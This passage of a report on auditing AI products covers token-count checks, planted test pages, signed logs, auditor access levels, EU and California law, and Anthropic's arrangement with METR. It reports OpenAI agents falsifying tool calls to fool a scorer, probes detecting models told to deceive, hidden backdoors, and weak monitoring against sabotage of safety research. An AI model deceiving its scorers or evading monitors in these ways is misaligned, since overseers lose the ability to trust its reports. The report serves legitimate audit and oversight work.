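The researchers counted a prediction as correct if it came within 33% of the true length. A version of PALACE built on a model with 1.5 billion parameters was correct for 88% of general questions, 64% of mathematics problems, 60% of medical questions and 58% of coding tasks. Many of the errors cancelled out over a whole dataset, so the predicted total was off by about 5% for general questions and 17% for medical ones. PALACE is therefore better suited to a business with thousands of bills than to a customer disputing one. Even the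 business could miss a provider adding 10% to every medical count, because that is within the usual error.

PALACE needs nothing from the provider to check an individual bill, but its training requires genuine reasoning traces from the provider's model, and presumably new ones whenever the model changes. The experiments used publicly readable traces from DeepSeek-R1 and a related model. A company that hides its model's reasoning to prevent copying would have to release some of it, and the auditor would have to trust that the examples were typical.

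In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later tested CoIn, PALACE and a third audit. They found that a provider could pass all three with inflated counts because each audit relied on evidence the provider controlled. These experiments simulated dishonest providers, so they don't show that any real company inflates its hidden counts.

Chen and colleagues use no evidence from the provider, but they test for a different practice, in which the provider reports every token correctly and raises the bill by making the visible answers longer than they need to be. It can do this with a hidden instruction, for example. The auditor sends each question twice, once unchanged and once with an added request that encourages a longer answer. The request makes the answer much longer in normal service, but has little effect if the provider is already lengthening its answers. With invented numbers,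 an honest service's answer might go from 200 tokens to 900, and a manipulated one from 2,000 to 2,200.

In trials on four open-weight models, this test detected 85.1% of manipulation on average and raised false alarms less than 2% of the time. The researchers then tried it on 15 commercial services and flagged seven. If all 15 were honest, a 2% false alarm rate would produce fewer than one flag on average. However, that rate comes from models the researchers ran themselves, and the commercial services may differ from those models in ways other than manipulation. The researchers also count any undisclosed lengthening as inflation, whatever the reason, so some of the seven may only have told their models to be thorough.

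### Repeating a request

Sending the same request many times is the simplest test of completeness. If a product omits the reasoning summary from one response in ten, 20 repeats will reveal at least one gap 88% of the time. Repetition also shows how much an artifact varies by chance, which an auditor needs to know before concluding that two revised prompts differ because only one of the requests mentioned Finland.

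The repeats should be close together in time. xAI planned to retire one of its image models on 2 November 2026 and serve requests for it with a newer one, without changing the response format. An auditor who sent half of the requests before that date and half after it would have tested two models under one name.

A record that is misleading in the same way every time passes this test. If a summariser always leaves out instructions about publishers, its summaries will agree across 20 repeats.

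### Comparing the API with the public product

An auditor has to collect some evidence from the public product to learn whether API records represent what ordinary users get. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, did this for social media. They ran two accounts during two election periods, recorded everything that appeared in the feeds, and requested the same posts through TikTok's and Meta's research interfaces. The interfaces systematically lost data. Some posts fell outside their scope, some arrived without details that users could see, and operational restrictions blocked others. The comparison tested completeness as well as representativeness, because the researchers already knew which posts had appeared in the feeds.

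*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* gives a mathematical argument for using a second source (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's model, a regulator tests a platform for discrimination through a special interface, and the platform answers with a fairer system than the one it uses on the public. As long as the answers meet the legal standard, no number of queries through that interface will reveal the switch.

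Evidence from the public product can reveal it, even if the auditor can't match the two sources perfectly. Let *p* be the accuracy of the matching when the platform is honest, and *γ* the share of answers that a dishonest platform changes. The chance that a pair of answers disagrees is then

$$\gamma p + (1-\gamma)(1-p)$$

In their experiment, the researchers matched records by inferring people's gender from their names, which was right 94.2% of the time. So with 127 comparisons, an honest platform would still produce about seven mismatches, and seldom more than 12. A platform that changed a tenth of its answers would produce about 19, and more than 12 about 94% of the time.

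The auditor has to measure *p* without the platform's help. If the platform could persuade the auditor that 15% of honest comparisons fail, 19 mismatches would look normal. The platform could also pass by recognising the auditor's accounts on the public product and treating them like API customers, or by showing the same false record in both the public product and the API.

### Comparing the artifact with the output

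Details from a genuine revised prompt should appear in the picture. When Urman and colleagues requested "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL·E 3 returned a revised prompt with the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in a eucalyptus tree in front. A koala is unlikely in a picture of a politician, so its appearance would be good evidence that the image model had received this text or something very like it. If several such details were missing from picture after picture, the auditor would have reason to doubt that the revised prompt was genuine, although image models do ignore parts of their prompts.

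The same kind of comparison raised the doubts about GPT-4o's search logs. Comparing reasoning text with the answer can reveal contradictions, which count against the text's faithfulness, though agreement between the two proves little.

A provider could pass a test that compares the revised prompt with the picture by writing the reported prompt after the picture is made. A description that software wrote from the finished picture would probably match it better than the real prompt does. The test would also miss hidden instructions that added to the revised prompt without contradicting it. An auditor could investigate by resubmitting the revised prompt with rewriting switched off, if the provider allows this, and checking whether similar pictures result.

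### Planting a test case

An auditor can also create a case with a known answer. To test a search log, the auditor could publish a web page containing an invented fact, such as the name of a mayor who doesn't exist, and ask the product a question that only this page answers. If the product gives the invented name and the log doesn't list the page, the log is incomplete. The auditor's web server also records visits to the page, providing a second record that the provider doesn't control. If the product used 50 such pages and the log listed 46 of them, the log's sensitivity for such pages would be 92%.

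Planted cases can also test whether a log is authentic. If the log shows that the product opened a planted page at a certain time, the server's record should show a visit at that time. A mismatch doesn't prove the log entry is false, because the product may have read a stored copy. Researchers use the same idea when they plant hints to test whether a reasoning model's stated reasoning is faithful.

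The result applies only to the kind of case the auditor plants. A log could list every obscure web page and still leave out articles from a news agency that has a private deal with the provider. A provider could also recognise test pages, perhaps because nobody else visits them, and log those requests more carefully than usual.

### Signing and hashing logs

Signatures and hashes protect a log's integrity. In a hashed log, each hash depends on its entry and the previous hash, so anyone who changes or deletes an entry has to recompute every later hash. A provider that controls the whole log can do that in seconds. It therefore has to give the latest hash to an outsider at regular intervals, before anyone knows which entries will matter.

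Signatures and hashes would not have detected the tool calls that OpenAI's agents falsified. They also can't reveal an action that was never logged, because its absence doesn't make any signature or hash check fail.

Special hardware could provide better evidence of authenticity. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which program ran inside it. Sun and colleagues report a slowdown of under 3%, though the provider would need suitable hardware and an agreed procedure for outsiders to check the certificates. Hoque and colleagues consider using this hardware to count tokens and sign a receipt, which would settle disputes about visible text. For hidden reasoning, a valid receipt would show how many tokens were counted, but the provider could have submitted text that the model never generated while answering. To rule this out, the certificate would have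 to cover the model's own computation, and Hoque and colleagues regard the overhead of doing that at scale as an open problem.

Sun and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 returned its full reasoning to customers in encrypted form. Customers who saved it have a copy that they can't read but that Anthropic can't later alter. If a court ordered Anthropic to decrypt a copy, the customer could compare it with the reasoning in Anthropic's own logs.

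## How much access researchers say auditors need

Auditors need many of these tests only because they can't look inside the product. If they had the raw reasoning traces, they wouldn't have to estimate how many admissions a summariser leaves out. If they could run each filter separately, they could see which one blocked a request. Researchers disagree about how much access providers should give. They have mostly discussed access to the model, so their conclusions apply only partly to the records a product makes while handling a request.

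### The case against relying on outputs

Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that nobody can try more than a tiny share of the inputs a model accepts. Auditors test what occurs to them, so they can easily miss a failure with an unusual trigger, such as a backdoor planted during training. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

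Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. Casper and colleagues give input and output filters as an example. With only black-box access, an auditor of DALL·E 3 could not have tested the image model separately from the filter that had suggestive pictures redrawn. Asking a language model to explain itself doesn't solve this problem, because its stated reasons often don't match its actual reasoning.

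White-box access makes stronger tests possible. Auditors can search systematically for harmful inputs using gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. They can also fine-tune the model (train it further on a few examples) to see whether this restores dangerous abilities that safety training had suppressed.

Casper and colleagues also think activations can provide evidence that a problem is absent. An auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to conservative or liberal users can query it, but this produces only examples of pandering or its absence. With the activations, the auditor could train a classifier to detect which kind of user the model is talking to. If the classifier failed, that would be better evidence that the model doesn't pander in this way. But few models would pass this test, because a capable model will almost certainly register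 a user's stated politics even if it never acts on them. The auditor would then have to go back to comparing answers.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how a company built, tested and deployed a system, including code, documentation, training data and internal test results. For example, an auditor who learned that an unrepresentative group of people had labelled the training data would know which social biases to test for. The auditor would also see from the company's own test results which risks it had neglected.

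This category is the closest to intermediate artifacts, but the paper's list doesn't include records of individual requests. An auditor could learn from documentation that an image product had a rewriter and what its instructions were, but would still need the revised prompt to learn whether the rewriter had added snow to a request for a picture of a Finnish lawyer.

### The case for starting with outputs

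Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that every auditor should have at least black-box access. Two models can behave differently even if they share the same training data or design. An auditor can spot likely problems by reading the data or the training code, but has to query the finished model to learn what it does.

Cen and Alur also see practical advantages in querying a model. It exposes little of the company's intellectual property and lets the auditor pose situations that haven't arisen yet. Auditors can use the same test on rival systems, and again after a developer changes a model's design. The test is also easy to repeat, unlike a test of human recruiters, who would all have to assess the same applications and might hide their real preferences.

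Cen and Alur go too far in describing the results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". The same question can get different answers through the API and the chat interface. Brundage and colleagues report that some providers switch to weaker models when their systems are overloaded, without telling evaluators, and that updates during an evaluation can invalidate earlier results. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as a problem for future work.

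To decide when an auditor needs more than black-box access, they treat an audit as a hypothesis test. Let *f* be the system and *g*(*f*) the amount by which it exceeds a legal limit, so that the system complies if *g*(*f*) is zero or less. For a hiring tool that may favour one group by no more than *η*, this is

$$g(f) = |\text{selection rate of group 1} - \text{selection rate of group 2}| - \eta$$

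The auditor has to start from a presumption, called the null hypothesis, and reject it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the presumption is that the company complies, the auditor has to prove a violation. Otherwise, the company has to prove that it complies.

In an invented example, selection rates for men and women may differ by at most five percentage points, and a tool selects 30% of 200 men and 22% of 200 women. The eight-point gap exceeds the limit by three points, but with so few applicants the excess could easily be due to chance (the standard error is about 4.4 points). The tool would pass if auditors presume compliance and fail if they presume non-compliance. With 5,000 applicants in each group, the same gap would be strong evidence of a violation. A company that benefits from a presumption of compliance therefore has a reason to release as little data as possible.

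Cen and Alur see a problem in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but don't specify whether auditors should presume that a tool complies. A test can produce significant evidence only against a presumption, so if auditors presumed compliance and the tool did comply, no amount of data would satisfy the rules.

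The presumption also determines who benefits when artifacts are missing. In the earlier news product example, 100 of 1,000 requests returned no reasoning summary, so the rate of favouritism could have been anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%. If a rule allowed up to 10%, a presumption of compliance would clear the provider because its own summaries were blank, while a presumption of non-compliance would give it a reason to fix them.

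The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur, citing Casper and colleagues, accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, because it can't show what developers intended and a test of overall rates may not reveal whether the system made a mistake in a particular case. Casper and colleagues also consider querying useful. The papers differ mainly over how much more access an auditor should normally get. Cen and Alur think full access to the development process is often unnecessary because nobody can tailor a large-scale audit to every system, while Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny. Neither paper discusses how far a tool log or a revised prompt could explain a particular case without exposing the model.

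### Trading access for data and computing power

Both papers rely on examples and earlier research. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, reported experiments on how much each additional level of access helps and whether auditors can make up for missing access with other resources.

They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor can see and estimates the answer to the audit question. They varied three resources:

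- Access began with the model's output, then added its numerical scores, then its hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer closest to the output.
- Data was the number of queries the auditor could make.
- Compute was the size of the probe, measured by its number of parameters.

The researchers trained probes 64 times with each of many combinations of these resources, then drew contour lines through the combinations that performed equally well. If a line connects a combination of little access and many queries to one of more access and few queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

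| | Fairness gap | Manipulated responses | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much do average predictions differ between two groups? | Does the reported response belong to another input? | Is the model lying? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Queries | 4 to 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | 100 to 3,000 for each model |
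| Probe parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Access reduced the average error for the fairness gap by only 0.01 to 0.03, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. Larger probes reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was at least moderately large. The small effect of access makes sense because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

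Access mattered most for detecting manipulated responses. To manipulate a response, the simulated developer received one input but reported the model's response to a similar input that produced the opposite prediction. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

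Probes given only the prediction stayed at about 0.5 regardless of data or compute. Averaged over all the data and compute budgets, adding the numerical score raised the result by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. Even with every layer, the average was only about 0.69. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

The simulated developer was also unusually cooperative. It lied about which input produced the response but handed over the genuine activations from the actual input. A real developer could fabricate the activations too, though Goyal and colleagues note that faking activations consistently across many layers would be harder than changing one output.

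For the lie test, the researchers used existing transcripts in which a user asked a language model whether a statement was true. In some, the system prompt instructed the model to deceive the user. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not that instruction. Adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

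Here, more data nearly replaced access. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers averaged 0.90, compared with 0.92 for probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score was 0.98. For Mistral, more data could fully make up for missing hidden layers. The value of access depended on the model, since the reply text alone gave 0.78 for Mistral but 0.91 for Gemma.

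The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they hadn't trained on. With the most data and full access, average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47 on these lies, about the same as guessing. More data often made the probes slightly worse on new kinds of lies, perhaps because they had learned details specific to the first kind.

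These results show what small probes can do with each resource, which may differ from what a resourceful auditor needs. In the main test, a lie was a wrong answer to a factual question that the model otherwise answered correctly. An auditor who looked up the facts would have caught every lie without access to activations, but might have mistaken some honest errors for lies. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods could do better with the same resources.

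All but four of the more than 3,000 models the researchers audited were small classifiers that took five numbers as input, so the first two tasks provide little evidence about a product such as ChatGPT. The researchers also did not vary access to logs, though they suggest doing so in future work. The closest evidence comes from the study of multi-component systems, in which fuller records made failures easier to locate, but that study did not test whether more queries could have had the same effect.

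Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each audit objective, which would let companies and auditors negotiate trade-offs among the three. Charnock and colleagues had written in January that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, they say a backdoor may be very hard to find from outputs even if the auditor has the full training data. Both positions can be right, because the possible trade-offs depend on what the auditor is looking for. Working them out for a closed product with Goyal and colleagues' method would still require every level of access and the correct answers.

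### Research APIs

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) draw on published research and interviews with 12 researchers to propose that providers build a research API with more functions than the commercial one. This is a form of structured access, in which outsiders use a model through a controlled interface and never receive a copy. Ordinary querying was enough for many evaluations at the time, but researchers who didn't know how a company had built its model often couldn't explain why it behaved as it did.

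A research API would let an auditor see the model's scores for possible next words, fine-tune the model and compare related versions of it. The provider would identify which model had answered and keep old versions available. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also recommends stable versions, as well as an access programme with an independent mediator.

None of these functions would return a revised prompt or a tool log. However, Bucknall and Trager warn that testing a model's behaviour may not be enough once models use tools, and a tool log becomes useful then.

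The provider would decide which functions to build. A board independent of the company's own research could decide which projects get access, with the most sensitive functions reserved for trusted researchers. The provider would still face some risk, because a rival can cheaply train an imitation using only a model's outputs. Even learning a model's size could encourage competitors to build one as large.

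### Legal protection for testing

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask providers to stop punishing researchers for testing released products. They report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. An artist who reported a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's image generator repeatedly lost access without warning or justification.

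Their proposal has two parts. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow disclosure rules, which usually include keeping a vulnerability confidential for 90 days. A technical safe harbour protects these testers' accounts from suspension and gives them an independent way to appeal.

The auditor would receive no new artifacts but could choose freely among those the product already shows. That would help with tests that require thousands of odd or forbidden requests, such as a study of which prompts a filter blocks. But the auditor still would not see which part of the product had stopped a response, which Longpre and colleagues describe as difficult to diagnose from outside.

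The main risk to the provider is that a malicious user could pose as a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits vet applicants and take responsibility for misuse of the accounts they authorise. They don't want the company to be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. OpenAI extended its protection to some model safety research after reading an early draft of the paper, but its scope remained somewhat unclear. A company's promise can't protect researchers from criminal charges if their tests produce illegal material.

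### Access levels

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for auditors who test models for dangerous capabilities. At level 1, the auditor queries the model before release, reads its raw reasoning and system prompt, and can switch its safety filters on and off. Level 2 adds the classifiers' responses, the model's probability scores and the ability to fine-tune it. Level 3 adds full access to activations and classifiers, along with filter thresholds and transcripts of internal tests.

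The company would choose the access level based on the model's risk, subject to legal requirements. Charnock and colleagues consider level 2 "clearly within reach" for leading companies and believe that existing safeguards can control the remaining risks. Classifier responses and thresholds would be the most sensitive artifacts because they could help people evade the classifiers.

Some existing arrangements fall short even of level 1, which requires at least 20 business days. The British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

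In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (a British security think tank), Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) adopted the same three levels but assigned some artifacts to different ones.

| Artifact | Charnock and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| System prompt | Level 1 | Level 2 |
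| Probability scores | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| Activations | Level 3 | Some at level 2, all at level 3 |
| Revised prompts | Not listed | Not listed |
| Tool logs from the auditor's own tests | Not listed | Not listed |

An agreement promising only "level 1 access" could therefore include or exclude the raw reasoning. Auditors would do better to name each artifact in the contract, especially since neither scheme lists tool logs or revised prompts.

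### Packages of internal evidence

Access to a model's internals helps only if the auditor can use what it reveals. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, July 2026) tested a format that would give auditors short entries about a model's internal workings, each with a source and a warning about its limits. The entries included labels for patterns in the model's activations and summaries of the words that its intermediate layers favoured.

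An AI auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote 600 reports on 60 passages from AI policies. It always saw the passage, but the other evidence it received varied. The internal entries described how another small model, Gemma 2 2B, had processed the passage. Reviewers scored some of the reports from 1 to 5, and higher scores were better on every measure except misuse of evidence.

| Evidence in addition to the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse |
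|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal entries | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

With internal entries alone, the reports cited more evidence (an average of 10.1 entries, compared with 3.9 for the notes) but relied less on the passage. In a further test, Yoo secretly gave the auditor internal entries from the wrong case, and it still cited an average of 9.7 of them. In 39 of 60 cases, the report was largely correct about the policy but seriously misused the irrelevant evidence. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak.

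The task gave internal evidence little chance to help, because the meaning of a policy doesn't depend on Gemma's activations. A stronger auditor than Qwen 2.5 7B might also have noticed the wrong entries. But the same problem could arise in any audit that uses AI to read large numbers of records, including tool logs, because a correct conclusion with many citations doesn't show that the auditor used the right evidence. Deliberately including a few records from the wrong case would be an easy way to check.

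Yoo's software selected the entries by a fixed procedure. In a real audit, someone would have to choose the tools and cases, and if the provider chose them, it could favour evidence that reflected well on its model. The provider would hand over descriptions instead of weights, so the risk of theft should be small, but detailed descriptions might help someone find weaknesses in its safeguards.

### Secrecy, privacy, security and cost

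Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, list seven security risks from outside access. The most serious for a company is probably theft of the model. Others include theft of an auditor's login details and auditors keeping their access after the work ends. Companies can easily limit such access with temporary accounts and a record of everything the auditor opens. Knowledge that an auditor carries from one company to another is harder to control, but Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies already face this risk when competitors hire their staff.

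For the most sensitive material, Casper and colleagues recommend secure on-site review, in which auditors examine the system at the company's offices and take no copies away. They compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear facilities. On-site review should work well for raw reasoning traces, and OpenAI used a version of it for the Hugging Face investigation. It protects the company's secrets better than the auditor's independence, because the company still controls the building and the computers, and usually chooses the records.

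Privacy is a separate problem because prompts and tool logs can contain users' medical questions or private emails. A secure room prevents copying, but the auditor still reads this material. Casper and colleagues describe an alternative in which auditors write their analysis using mock versions of the model and data, then submit it to run on the real ones. An auditor could count how often a news product's searches favoured one publisher this way, without reading anyone's conversation. The auditor would then depend on the provider to run the analysis on complete and genuine logs. Secure hardware could help with this, but Charnock and colleagues say such tools still need to become more efficient and easier to use.

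The provider has to assign staff to supervise the auditor, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest reducing this burden with standard procedures and a single contact person. The auditor, in turn, may have to travel and work on the provider's schedule, which favours well-funded organisations over journalists and small university groups.

These objections are much weaker for artifacts from the auditor's own requests. A revised prompt or a list of searches contains no other user's data and reveals nothing about the model's weights. Providers can return these records through the API, without a supervised room, and several already return some of them to paying customers. A provider could still reasonably withhold filter scores to prevent evasion and raw reasoning to prevent copying.

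## Access under law and under company agreements

Anyone with an API account can request a reasoning summary, but getting the raw trace behind it requires a legal power or the provider's consent. If the news product keeps favouring one publisher and the reason never appears in its summaries, an auditor would want the raw reasoning for those requests, the complete search log and any instructions about publishers. A few laws let officials, researchers or litigants demand such records. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to show some internal records to embedded assessors, small teams of outside evaluators who work inside the company.

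### Regulators' powers under the AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documentation that a model's provider has to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether the provider complies with the Act. The Commission can do this even if no accident has happened. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to request information, but can't request it from the provider itself.

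Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model directly if the provider's information was insufficient or the model may pose a risk across the EU. The Commission can appoint outside experts for this and demand access to it through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses, or that answers a request with misleading information, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

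These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to show how far they extend. The Commission could probably obtain raw reasoning traces if they were relevant to one of the provider's duties, such as assessing whether a powerful model could cause serious harm. It would struggle to justify the same request for the news product, because the duties for general-purpose models don't include fairness to publishers. The Act also doesn't require these providers to save every trace, so some may be deleted before the Commission requests them.

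Article 12 of the Act does require "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or marks exams, to record events automatically. The company that built the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. A national authority can demand the builder's logs with a reasoned request. For most of these systems, the Act describes what the logs should be useful for, such as spotting risks, but doesn't list the fields they need, so a hiring tool could log every applicant's score and leave out the reasoning.

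The logging duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so an auditor who plans to rely on these logs should first check which date applies. The duties would not cover the news product, because summarising the news is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Researchers' rights under the Digital Services Act

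Journalists and academics can't use the AI Act's powers. However, the Digital Services Act, which created the EU's database of moderation decisions, gives researchers a right to data under Article 40. To qualify, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern a systemic risk in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health, or a platform's measures against one.

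A national regulator vets the researchers and sends the request to the platform. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that releasing them would endanger security or trade secrets. If it does, it must propose an alternative. The regulator, not the company, makes the final decision, which is a big difference from the agreements described below.

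The Commission's detailed rules for this procedure, known as the delegated act, came into force on 29 October 2025. A separate part of Article 40 covers publicly visible platform data, and nonprofit organisations can use it too. The Commission enforced that part in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

Article 40 applies only to platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search and Bing are on the list, so Article 40 should cover the AI summaries built into them. X is also on the list, and the Commission opened an investigation into Grok's role there in January 2026. Coverage is less clear for chatbots with their own websites. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, but the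 article applies to a service only after the Commission designates it.

A researcher studying why Google's AI summaries give unsupported medical answers would have a good case for data access under Article 40. Such answers pose a risk to public health, and the queries and retrieved pages behind a sample of them would show whether the search or the summary was at fault. Google could argue that those records reveal trade secrets, but it would then have to offer an alternative.

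### Incident reports in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services without being asked. They normally have 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. Developers don't have to attach transcripts or logs, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to the report.

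Goyal and colleagues point out that OpenAI did not have to report even the attack on Hugging Face, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or the harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

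That last part comes closest to the Hugging Face case, since the agents falsified tool calls to fool a scorer. OpenAI was running an evaluation at the time, but ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception, so lawyers could dispute whether the exception applied. Even if it did not, a lawyer would still have had to show the greater catastrophic risk. The public's knowledge of the attack therefore comes from what the two companies chose to publish and from the outsiders OpenAI chose to let in.

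### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

A judge can order a company to hand over far more than a regulator's form requires. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted to check how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. In November she ordered it to produce a random sample of 20 million conversations, with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld that order in January 2026.

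OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to the case, which would leave at most about 2,000 relevant ones. It offered to search the sample and hand over only those. The judges refused, partly because conversations without copied articles could also matter to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. The ruling also meant that the publishers did not have to rely on a search designed by OpenAI, whereas the Hugging Face investigators' first transcripts came from a search designed by the company they were investigating.

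This is the largest known disclosure of ordinary people's use of an AI product, but it contains few intermediate artifacts. The sample consists of prompts and outputs from December 2022 to November 2024, and most of that period came before OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. A protective order restricts the logs to the lawyers and experts in the case, so other researchers can't use them to study ChatGPT.

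Under the same rules of evidence, the court in *Raine v. OpenAI* could order the company to produce the original moderation scores for Adam Raine's messages. But such an order requires a legal claim, a record relevant to that claim, and a case that lasts long enough for a judge to rule. An auditor can't use these rules to demand a product's logs merely because they suspect it is biased.

### Anthropic and METR

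Companies can open their records without any of these conditions. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares them to the resident examiners regulators place inside large banks.

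*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, by the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026), gives the fullest account of the terms. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risks. It withholds a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It excludes architecture because METR also works with rival companies and could leak it by accident, though Anthropic may approve exceptions. The six members of the METR team must not tell the rest of METR what they learn.

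The exclusion of customer data matters most for intermediate artifacts. If a newspaper's readers receive misleading summaries of Claude's reasoning, METR can't look up the raw traces, because they come from a customer's conversations. It could presumably send its own requests through an ordinary account instead and then find the internal records of those requests.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. In the lowest tier, Anthropic decides what evaluators see, and they need its approval to publish anything. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can make them remove information in certain agreed categories, but they can state publicly whether they think a removal was justified. METR is in the top tier, which has the same publishing rights as the middle tier and much deeper access. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it makes the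 final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the agreed categories.

Most of what METR has published came from work that began before these terms. On 20 October it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report under an agreement that let the company block publication or redact anything. Anthropic reportedly did neither. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards.

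METR had also read the unredacted risk report, which included examples of past worrying behaviour and how Anthropic's monitors had responded. After seeing them, METR judged the monitoring weaker, and two ways of sabotaging safety research riskier, than it would have from the public version. A careful outsider who read only the public version would have been more reassured than the evidence warranted. METR recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

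In a second example, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found in the private version that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, but people outside the company could not have known from it how close the figure was to two.

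The public may see little of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so under a right to redact any non-public information, which is broader than the categories agreed in the October terms. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

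Readers can see some of the uncertainty. By Brinsa's account, the benchmark data gave an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also had informal polls from Slack, the company's messaging tool, in which staff felt on average 12 times faster at their own work, but it treated these as very loose evidence. Readers can't check how METR arrived at "about twice", because evidence that may have been decisive is missing. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details could help other labs go faster.

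On the same day, METR published a further finding, unfavorable to Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

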